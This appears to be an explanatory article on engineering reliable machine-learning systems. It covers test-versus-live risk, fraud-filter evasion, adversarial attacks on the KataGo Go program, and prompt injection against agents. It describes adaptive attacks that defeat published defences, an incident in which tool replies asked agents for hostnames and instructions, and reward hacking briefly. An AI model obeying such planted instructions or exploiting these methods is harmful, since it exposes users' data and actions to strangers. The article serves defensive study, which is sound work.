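# Engineering reliable AI systems: failures from attackers, offline-online mismatch and feedback

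## What reliability means for a system that learns from data

Reliability engineering is the study of how products fail, how often and under what conditions, and of how to make those failures rarer and milder. Aviation, nuclear power and car making all rely on it. It is harder to apply to machine learning, where engineers produce a system's behaviour by fitting a mathematical function to data instead of writing it rule by rule. Spam filters, recommenders, medical image readers and chatbots are all built this way. Engineers judge such a system mainly by running it on stored examples, but a system that does very well on those examples can still fail once people depend on it. It may fail because someone attacks it, because the conditions of use differ from those of the test, or because its own outputs change the data it later receives.

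### Basic terms, and a fraud filter

A hypothetical company processes card payments and wants to stop the fraudulent ones. Its filter receives each payment's amount, time, shop and delivery address, along with the card's recent history, and must pass or block the payment within a fraction of a second. The filter uses a model, a function with adjustable numbers (its parameters) that turns an input into an output. Here the model turns a payment into a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the company blocks every payment that scores above a chosen threshold.

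A loss is a number that measures how bad an output was, given the truth. Suppose the company counts €100 for each fraud it lets through and €5 for each honest payment it blocks. Engineers train the model by adjusting its parameters until the average loss (in practice often a smoother substitute for it) is low on a training set, which is a set of past payments with known outcomes. They then measure the loss on a test set of other past payments that they kept out of training.

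A language model is one that developers first train to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then adjust for narrower work such as conversation. An agent is a language model that completes a task by taking actions through tools over many steps. For example, it might look up an order, check a policy and issue a refund. Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, giving it a numerical reward, and adjusting its parameters to make higher-reward actions more likely.

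Once in service, a system of this sort goes round a circuit:

data → training → offline test → release → live use → logs → retraining

"Offline" means measured on stored data before release, and "online" means measured in live use. The logs contain the payments, the scores and the decisions. The company learns which payments were fraudulent later, when cardholders dispute charges they never made. For some systems the delay is much longer. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, use the example of a bank that predicts loan defaults and may wait years to learn whether a prediction was right. The company builds its next training set from the logs, and the cycle repeats.

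Suppose the filter's test set contains 200 frauds in every 100,000 payments, and the filter misses 20 of them and blocks 100 honest payments. It is right 99.88 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 2.5 cents per payment. A filter that blocks nothing is right 99.8 per cent of the time, with an average loss of 20 cents. The percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of what the company cares about, because it differs by only 0.08 points between the two filters while the loss differs by a factor of eight.

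### What a reliability claim has to contain

Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function over a stated period under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a similar international definition. *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the NIST text leaves open what it means to perform as required and which circumstances are relevant. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) offer a workable answer in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence.

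The definition of failure has to cover how a system reached its result as well as the result. An agent that issues the correct refund with a credential it was not authorised to use has failed. According to Pan and colleagues, a language model that gives a correct answer after an invalid chain of reasoning has also failed, whereas a system that notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person has behaved reliably. This standard is stricter than most users would apply, but it makes sense for systems that act repeatedly, since unsound reasoning that led to a correct result once may well not do so again.

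Operating conditions are the users, inputs, tools and threats that the claim covers. For the fraud filter, they might be card payments in euros from shops already on the platform, with fraudsters who can see whether a payment went through but cannot see the score. If the conditions left out fraudsters, the claim would apply only where nobody attempts fraud.

Evidence of reliability means measured results for the configuration in service, and it no longer applies once the model, the data or the tools change. Failures also need to be counted relative to the amount of use. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with reports from companies that tested self-driving cars on California's public roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The reports count disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per thousand miles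 was about seven times as high, at 0.593 compared with 0.083. Even this rate depends on how failure is defined, because a disengagement is not a crash, and the count misses dangerous driving in which no human took over.

How much evidence is enough depends on the failure rate one can tolerate. George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania quoted in the trade magazine Lab Manager, says people in machine learning may be satisfied with 95 or 97 per cent accuracy, whereas the error rate wanted in safety-critical systems is 10⁻⁹. Ordinary testing cannot demonstrate so low a rate, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure, all drawn from the conditions of use.

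Reliability is different from capability, which is what a system can do and is measured by average accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose two agents each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. One always fails on the same recognisable tenth, such as requests involving foreign currency, so its owner can send those to a person. The other fails at random and, if its attempts are independent, completes ten tasks in a row only 35 per cent of the time. Because average accuracy doesn't distinguish between such agents, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. It found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. A system capable enough never to err under any condition would be reliable by definition, and these measures would be redundant. For any other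 system, average accuracy doesn't show where the errors fall, how often they recur or how serious they are.

Papers differ on how robustness relates to reliability. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) defines robustness as a trained model's capacity to keep its predictive performance under specified changes to its inputs, whether the changes come from an adversary or from natural causes such as weather. In *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025) separate the two concepts, attributing a model's failure either to a lack of reliability or to a lack of robustness. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one dimension of reliability. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), an aviation paper, equates a model's expected error with the largest failure probability the system can tolerate.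 It suggests dividing that probability between failures of robustness and failures on ordinary unseen inputs, but leaves the division to future work.

Much of this disagreement is about where to draw the operating conditions. If the fraud filter goes wrong in December, it is unreliable when its conditions include the Christmas season, but counts as reliable and not robust to the season when they exclude December. An engineer can therefore raise a system's reliability on paper by narrowing the conditions, so it makes sense to read them before the reliability percentage.

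Nor does robustness to one change promise robustness to another. The CSET article describes a Stanford project that evaluated more than 500 image models on recognising animals, classifying cancer in medical images and identifying land use from satellites. The team scored each model on five measures:

- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on slightly different data
- recognition of data unlike anything in training
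- honesty of stated confidence
- resistance to tampering

Almost every change to training improved only one of them. The main exception was starting from a model already trained on a broad, loosely related task, which raised the combined score by over 10 per cent but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. That is encouraging for language models, which developers build this way, but the evidence comes from image classifiers and may not hold for language models.

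### Weak contracts

Programmers can build very large systems out of parts that strangers wrote because each part comes with a contract that it will return an output with the agreed property for any input of the agreed type. Bottou (2015), in the keynote *Two big challenges in machine learning*, argued that learned components break this arrangement. If a programmer finds an inventive use for a sorting routine, the program works because the routine sorts even strange data. An equally inventive use of a trained object recogniser can fail because the recogniser receives pictures unlike those in its test set and returns nonsense. Bottou added that collecting new data and retraining may or may not help.

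Bottou imagined a recogniser advertised as detecting a thousand kinds of object "with less than 1% errors", and called this promise a weak contract. The figure is the error rate on one test set with a particular mix of pictures, not the chance of error on every picture. If night photographs make up 0.5% of the test set, the recogniser can fail on all of them and the claim can still be accurate, but a customer who mounts it on a night camera will see it fail every time.

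Engineers can write a stronger contract for some tasks. For example, a programmer can write a procedure that provably decides whether a drawn shape is all in one piece, because that property has an exact mathematical definition. There is no such definition of what makes a shape represent a mouse. Engineers use learning when the specification is missing, and substitute many examples for it. The weakness of the contract therefore comes from the choice of task as much as from any defect in the method.

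Bottou conceded that the contrast is one of degree, since ordinary software also misbehaves in ways its specification doesn't cover. He also pointed to methods that strengthen the assurance a learned component offers by letting it decline to answer, which trades coverage for accuracy on the remaining cases. Larger models and broader data have since widened the range of inputs that learned systems handle well, but they don't guarantee good performance on every kind of input. A modern reliability claim includes the operating conditions that Bottou's imaginary advertisement left out.

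Companies also use the learning procedure itself as a software component, retraining it on a schedule, and here the contract is weaker still. The procedure's output depends on its training data, and in a large product those data depend on every other module. Bottou's examples were a model of clicks on a web page and two teams working on the same page. If a colleague changes the page's layout, the click data can change, and so can the model trained on them, even if its code stays the same.

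### Test risk and live risk

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, was an early attempt to classify the resulting failures. It separates intentional failures, which an adversary causes, from unintentional ones, in which a system produces a formally correct but unsafe outcome. In seven of the eleven intentional failures, the attacker sends queries or data much as any user might, without breaching access in the traditional sense. The six unintentional failures include distributional shift, where the system meets an environment unlike the one in its tests; incomplete testing; and reward hacking, where a system trained by reinforcement learning exploits a gap between the stated reward and the intended one.

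The division was useful to security teams and lawyers, who need to know whether there is a culprit. It has no category for a system whose outputs alter its own later data. The closest example listed is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations and picked up what hostile users fed it. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify Tay as a case of poisoning, the deliberate contamination of training data. That is fair, but Tay would still have learned from its conversations if every user had meant well.

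A little notation gives a tidier division. Write θ for the model's parameters, z for one case (a payment together with the truth about it) and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on that case. Risk is expected loss, the average over cases drawn from some distribution, which is a rule for how often each kind of case turns up. An offline test estimates

Test risk(θ) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from P₀

where E denotes the average and P₀ is the fixed distribution behind the stored data. Bottou observed that progress in machine learning had come largely from a single kind of experiment, fitting a training set and reporting on a test set, and this is the quantity such an experiment reports. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) likewise notes that traditional machine learning assumed one unchanging distribution, and that the resulting methods break down when the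 distribution changes. In live use the quantity of interest is

Live risk(θ, t) = E[ ℓ(z; θ) ], with z drawn from P(t, a, θ)

where t is the time, a is what attackers are doing, and θ appears again because the model in service affects which cases arrive. If P(t, a, θ) always equalled P₀, a large enough test would settle the matter. Each of the three arguments is a way for it not to.

Dependence on t produces mismatch, for example when the company signs up shops in a new country, or when honest customers buy expensive items at odd hours during the holidays and send them to other people's homes. The mismatch can also exist from the day of release if the stored payments never resembled the live ones. Because z contains the inputs as the model receives them, software that sends amounts in cents to a model trained on euros also changes the distribution, even if customers behave as before.

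Fraudsters look for a payment filter's errors, which ordinary customers have no reason to do. A gang with a stock of stolen cards varies its orders until one goes through, then repeats the successful pattern. A blind spot that covered only a handful of test payments now lets through many fraudulent ones, and the average loss moves towards the worst case.

The second appearance of θ represents feedback. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) started the formal study of this effect and gave it its name. A navigation service that sends everyone down the fastest road makes that road slow, even though nobody is trying to deceive it. When the fraud filter blocks honest customers' payments, they try again, and it blocks those attempts too because several in a minute look like a thief testing a card. The filter also affects the data available to train its successor. A blocked payment never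 goes through, so no cardholder disputes it, and nobody can tell from the logs whether the block was right.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how these effects can add up while the model's parameters stay the same. Each row keeps the conditions from the rows above and adds one more. Counts are per 100,000 payments, 200 of them fraudulent.

| Conditions | Frauds missed | Honest payments blocked | Average loss per payment |
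|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | 20 | 100 | 2.5 cents |
| Live use in the holiday season | 20 | 500 | 4.5 cents |
| A gang finds a blind spot | 70 | 500 | 9.5 cents |
| Blocked customers retry | 70 | 700 | 10.5 cents |

The size of each step depends on the order in which one adds the conditions, so the table does not measure which cause matters most. The causes also overlap. Fraudsters respond to the filter they face, which is why Kehrenberg and colleagues can treat adversarial attacks as a special case of performative prediction. Keeping a as its own argument is still worthwhile, because an opponent who searches for errors requires different defences from people who merely react.

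A system can have low live risk and still be unreliable. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) splits a new model's live risk into its risk on the data that the current model produces and the change in risk that comes from the new model shifting the data. A company can reduce the first part by learning to predict better, and the second by steering, which means moving the world towards cases where the loss is small. If a fraud filter keeps blocking travellers until they switch to other cards, its average loss will fall because the payments hardest to judge have stopped arriving. Whether that counts as success depends on whether the definition of failure includes losing those customers.

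## How an attacker turns rare errors into frequent ones

The fraud filter's offline test gave an average loss of 2.5 cents per payment. That figure estimates the test risk, E[ ℓ(z; θ) ] with z drawn from P₀, so it describes payments as they happened to arrive. For someone who picks payments on purpose, a different quantity matters:

Worst-case loss(θ) = max ℓ(z; θ), over all z in S

Here S is the set of cases an attacker can produce. Unlike the average, the maximum doesn't depend on how often a case occurs, so one mistake the attacker can reach is enough to determine it. For the filter, the maximum is €100, the cost of a missed fraud, whether the filter has one blind spot or fifty.

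A low average loss limits how common large losses can be. If the average is 2.5 cents, at most one payment in 4,000 can lose €100, because any more would push the average above 2.5 cents. But this limit holds only for payments drawn from P₀, and an attacker's payments come from a different distribution. Nearly every learned system makes some error that an attacker could trigger, so in practice systems differ in how much work it takes to find the error and how long it stays usable.

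### Repeated attempts

Suppose a filter errs on one input in 1,000 and an attacker submits inputs at random. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.001, the chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. The payment company's filter misses 20 of every 200 frauds, so p for a fraudulent payment is 0.1. Ten independent attempts then have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success.

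The formula's assumption that attempts are independent is a strong one. If a filter always gives the same payment the same score, a payment it blocks once will be blocked every time, so an attacker who only repeats a payment can succeed less often than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from the replies does better. A lock with three ten-digit dials has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, 30 tries are enough. A blocked payment reveals less than a click, but when a small change turns a block into a pass, the attacker learns which detail mattered.

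Once an attack succeeds, the attacker can also repeat it. With p = 0.001, the median attacker first gets through after about 700 attempts. If that attacker then reuses the same pattern successfully 700 times, half of all their attempts will have succeeded, even though the filter's measured error rate was one in 1,000. How quickly the company notices and closes the gap may therefore matter as much as the original error rate.

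### Evasion as a game of moves and costs

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a formal game. They observed that data-mining methods generally assumed that the source of the data doesn't depend on the model. Methods that track drift don't fix this, because they account for data changing over time but not in response to the classifier.

One player owns a classifier C, which labels each item x as malicious or innocent. The other, the adversary, can replace a malicious item x with a disguised version A(x), and leaves innocent items alone. Each tries to maximise an expected utility:

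Owner: Σ P(x, y) · [ U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of measuring the features used ]

Adversary: Σ P(x, y) · [ U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ]

The sums run over all items x and true labels y. U_C and U_A are what each player gains or loses from a given decision, and W is the total penalty the adversary incurs for the changes it makes. For example, a spammer who removes every suspicious word also removes the sales pitch.

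Dalvi and colleagues worked the game out for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and flags the item if the sum passes a threshold. Call the excess over the threshold the gap. The adversary's best move is the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap, and it is worth making only if it costs less than a successful disguise earns. Here is an invented case in which a fraudulent payment exceeds the threshold by 2.8:

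| Change to the payment | Reduction in score | Cost to the gang |
|---|---|---|
| Split it into smaller payments | 2.0 | €30 |
| Buy goods that are harder to resell | 2.5 | €50 |
| Pay at an ordinary hour | 1.0 | €5 |

No single change is enough. The cheapest disguise that works is to split the payment and move the hour, which together remove 3.0 for €35. The gang will use it if getting through is worth €100. If the company retrains the filter so that the cheapest disguise costs €110, the gang should give up, even though a working disguise still exists. A defender can therefore stop an attack without removing every error. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title, also gives payment splitting as an example of what fraudsters might learn to do.

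With many features, finding the disguise that takes the least effort is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general. Dalvi and colleagues found a fast approximate method that works by rounding the scores, so the computation is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. Predicting where repeated moves by the attacker and the classifier will settle is much harder. If every change either takes one unit of effort or is impossible, there is always a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether one exists when changes can take different amounts of effort, and studied mainly one move by each side. In their spam experiments, a classifier trained to expect the disguises could greatly outperform an ordinary one.

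The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the adversary knows the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the second assumption unrealistic and studied what an attacker could learn by querying the classifier. They measured the attacker's cost as a weighted sum of how far each feature moves from the value the attacker would ideally use. For linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, they gave efficient methods for learning enough to attack and showed that they work on real spam data. Keeping the model's parameters secret therefore gives little protection to a simple filter that answers unlimited queries.

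### Small changes to the input

Altering an input at the time of use so that a model gets it wrong is called evasion, and researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. For these, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite work by Biggio and colleagues from 2013 and by Szegedy and colleagues from 2014. The result that drew wide attention was that an image classifier could mislabel a photograph after changes too small for a person to notice. The relevant loss lies between the average and the worst case:

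Loss under small changes(θ) = E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], over all δ no larger than ε

The inputs x still come from ordinary data, but the attacker adds to each the most damaging change δ within a size limit ε.

A rough calculation shows why tiny changes are enough to fool a classifier. A modest colour image has about 150,000 numbers. Suppose an invisible change to any one of them shifts the classifier's score by 0.0001. With random noise, some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.04. If an attacker chooses every change to shift the score in the same direction, it moves by 15. Real networks are not this linear, but the difference explains how a model can pass a test with random noise and still fail against an attacker.

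An attacker needs information to choose the right direction, so the level of access matters. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels. An attacker who knows all the model's parameters can calculate which change does the most damage. One who sees only scores can make a change and check whether the score falls from, say, 0.91 to 0.88. One who sees only final outputs has to learn from which attempts pass and which are blocked, as the card gang does. However, an attacker with limited access to a closed model can sometimes develop an attack on a similar public model and then use it on the closed one.

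Nasr and colleagues argue for testing against an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, as has long been standard in cryptography. They also report that full knowledge helps less against language models than against image classifiers. Text can't be adjusted gradually, and a small change of wording can have a large and unpredictable effect, so methods that calculate which way to change the input are unreliable. Skilled people working by trial and error regularly beat these methods.

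Researchers have mostly answered these attacks one at a time, but an attacker needs only one undefended route. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes the resulting cycle. Researchers trained models against single-step attacks, and attackers responded with multi-step ones. Researchers countered those with a technique called defensive distillation, which attackers then broke.

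### A superhuman Go program that loses to bad play

Go, the board game in which players place stones to surround territory, is a good test of whether the problem fades as systems become more capable. Go programs are far stronger than any human, the rules allow few kinds of input, and the programs train against an opponent from the start because they learn by playing against themselves.

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search, measured in visits per move, explores possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its parameters. The adversary started from random play and faced frozen copies of KataGo,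 beginning with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. The team then barred KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

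So the researchers ran the same training against the patched program. The new adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much compute as training KataGo.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched, no search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched, 4,096 visits | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Unpatched, 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
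| Unpatched, 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| Unpatched, 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, one move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware, and few users would wait that long. The extra search helps, but KataGo still loses most of its games against the attacker.

The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it, so it does not beat KataGo by being a stronger player overall. KataGo's own estimates were not a useful warning. In a typical loss, the program put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often lowered that estimate only one move before the capture.

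The weakness was also simple enough for a person to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists 14 successful exploits in 15 games against a top KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would expect to beat anyone.

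KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won fewer than one game in 50 against a new version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) followed up this work by testing three defences. The first, KataGo's continued training on ring positions, cut the original adversary's win rate to zero. Training that adversary further, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence, raised its win rate to 92 per cent. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A newly trained adversary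 won 81 per cent at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the design behind most language models. The new system played at roughly top human level but lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained ring attack. They now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since an opponent with the same blind spot is unlikely to exploit it. A much deeper transformer or some other design might still resist the attack.

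The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack, and stopping any one fixed attack took little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Training against enough varied attacks might eventually make a Go program impractical to exploit, but none of the three defences achieved this.

Go programs are still strong. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won an official game against KataGo for the first time in July 2026, with a two-stone handicap, according to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*. A month later the Chinese champion Ke Jie told viewers of a live stream that people can beat the best programs by playing messy, foolish-looking moves, even when the program gets a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) also reports Ke's belief that this would have beaten AlphaGo,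 the program that defeated Ke in 2017, though nobody tried it at the time. The Go analysis service AI Sensei has since moved to new transformer networks for KataGo, which it finds stronger. Given how Tseng and colleagues' transformer fared, the new design alone is no reason to expect immunity.

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but there is a little evidence from a digital card game too. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other ended up 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although each defence had only one such run. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means beating strong opponents, from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. Only perfect play limits the worst case, and a win rate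 does not measure whether play is perfect.

### Prompt injection

Attackers can exploit language models in a way that has no counterpart in Go. A language model receives its input as one sequence of words and word fragments. For an email assistant, the sequence might contain the developer's rules, then the user's request for a summary, then the text of an email from a stranger. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material like that email so that the model acts against its user.

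Conventional software can keep commands and data separate because a programmer decides which parts the machine will execute. A language model has no such separation. Developers can put markers around the email and train the model to treat everything between them as information, but training makes this behavior more likely without guaranteeing it, so it is a weak contract in Bottou's sense. Developers also cannot train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document, because users often want it to follow them, for example when they ask an agent to work through a to-do list. Whether the model should follow an instruction depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and the words alone may not show either.

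Nasr and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around the developer's rules. Users mostly jailbreak a model to get content that could harm the public. Prompt injection usually harms the user, who may lose private data or files, or whose agent may send messages in their name.

If a model can only write text, a successful injection produces a bad answer, which the user can read and reject. An agent can also take actions, and may do so before anyone checks its output. The result of each action goes back into the model's input and may contain more text written by strangers. To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that reads the planted text, has access to private data and can send that data out. Many useful agents meet all three conditions.

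The damage depends on both how the attacker reaches the agent and what the agent is allowed to do. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside a web browser. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and set off built-in tasks that read the user's email, documents and calendar. The fault lay in software that did not check whether the click was real, rather than in prompt injection. Manifold raised its severity rating from high to critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking, because the assistant would then read their data silently.

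An attacker who plants text on a web page gets another attempt, with little extra effort, every time an agent reads it. If each reading had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 readings would be about 63 per cent. But many agents run on the same model, so their responses are unlikely to be independent. Text that fails on one agent will probably fail on most, while text that works may work on a great many. The attacker can also revise the text after seeing which defence is in place. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, includes this advantage in its tests.

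*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose by August 2026. A well-documented case from that December involved an established company, Alibaba Cloud. A developer in China was using an AI agent to run routine queries through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some replies included a long block of English text addressed to the agent. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text contained requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools.

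Alibaba Cloud said it meant the text as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such prompts. This explanation is incomplete, because the developer could also get the text with a single request, while another forum user could not reproduce it at all. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any agent did. The replies carried a valid security certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so an agent that checked it would have confirmed who sent the text, but not whether it was safe to obey.

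## How defences against attackers are built and tested

A developer about to release an agent needs to know how often prompt injection will work against it. The easiest test is to collect injections that have worked elsewhere, plant them in test documents and measure the share that succeed, which is called the attack success rate.

The payment company could test its filter the same way, by replaying last year's frauds. If the filter blocks 99 per cent of them, it has learned last year's patterns, but the gangs have since seen which payments are blocked and changed their methods. A fixed list of attacks therefore overstates security, and does so even more if the engineers kept adjusting the filter until it blocked those particular frauds.

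An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs or revises in response to the particular defence it faces. The two kinds of test measure different things:

Static rate = share of the attacks on a fixed list that succeed

Adaptive rate = share of tasks in which an attacker who reacts to the defence succeeds within k attempts

An adaptive attacker can start with the listed attacks and then try others. The adaptive rate also depends on k and on what the attacker can see, so it means little unless the tester states both.

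### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Each attack repeats a loop that proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient methods calculate which changes of wording should help. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. Search methods have a model rewrite the most promising candidates over many generations. For the fourth, more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand in an online competition.

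The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences:

| Kind of defence | Defences attacked | Success of the automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for each |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
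| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The search attack changed the results most for two simple defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Spotlighting uses markers to help the model distinguish trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, attackers succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. The search attack raised this to more than 95 per cent for both defences. Repeating the request helps little when the planted text presents the attacker's task as a necessary step towards what the user wants. Spotlighting also did little in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of injections that tamper with the user's own task. It lowered the attack success rate from 23.2 to 22.1 per cent on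 one model and from 11.1 to 8.1 per cent on another.

Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. On a subset where they compared attack methods directly, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time, so a defence that withstands an automated attack may still fail against human attackers.

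A tester who stops early can also miss a weakness, because a defence may hold for many rounds before it fails. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's standing instructions and had a second model try to extract them, with ten attacks per round. After 25 rounds, none of the five defences that relied on wording or on screening the input had fully failed. When the attacker could continue for up to 500 rounds, all five reached a leak score of at least 0.9 out of 1. The first failed in round 39 and the last in round 277, each after a long period of near-zero scores.

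Adaptive tests, by contrast, can overstate the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, describes its adaptive tests as deliberately permissive. The attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets many attempts at each, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair reason not to treat a laboratory success rate as a forecast. But it applies less to widely sold products than to a company's private system, because anyone can open an account with a commercial agent and practise on it.

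### Training on attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks during training and rewards it for responding correctly. In its full form it is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of E[ max ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) ], over all δ in S

The inner part is the loss under the attacker's most damaging change, where S is now the set of permitted changes. The outer step adjusts θ to reduce that loss. The search for damaging changes then starts again against the adjusted model, so each update uses attacks found against the current model.

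For images, S can be all changes too small to see, and a short calculation finds one that is close to the most damaging. For an agent that reads email, S would have to contain every passage a stranger might write, and no known method searches that set reliably. Developers often skip the inner search and train on a collection of attacks gathered once. Nasr and colleagues point out that this approach had already failed for image classifiers. Those classifiers became meaningfully robust only when training recomputed the attacks inside the loop, and then only to the kinds of change in S. Static attacks succeeded a reported 2 per cent of the time against MetaSecAlign, a language model trained on a prepared collection, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

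A bigger collection of attacks does not necessarily help. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, as sources of training data. Each attacked the same undefended model on 560 simulated tasks, and the researchers then trained the model on the attacks that had worked. They tested the result on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks that were not used in training. Two of these were adaptive, with about 250 attempts per task. The table gives the worst of the three results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, after training by reinforcement learning.

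| Source of training attacks | Training tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 33.4% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |
| PISmith | 68.8% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |

PISmith did better in the laboratory than the other attacker, but training on its attacks produced the weaker defence. He and colleagues suspect this is because PISmith's attacks are repetitive. Once it finds a trick that works, it earns its reward by rewording that trick for task after task, so thousands of examples may teach the model to resist only a few ideas. To check, they had a language model identify the strategies in each attacker's collection of attacks and grade how well those strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For both collections, adding more attacks soon stopped raising the grade.

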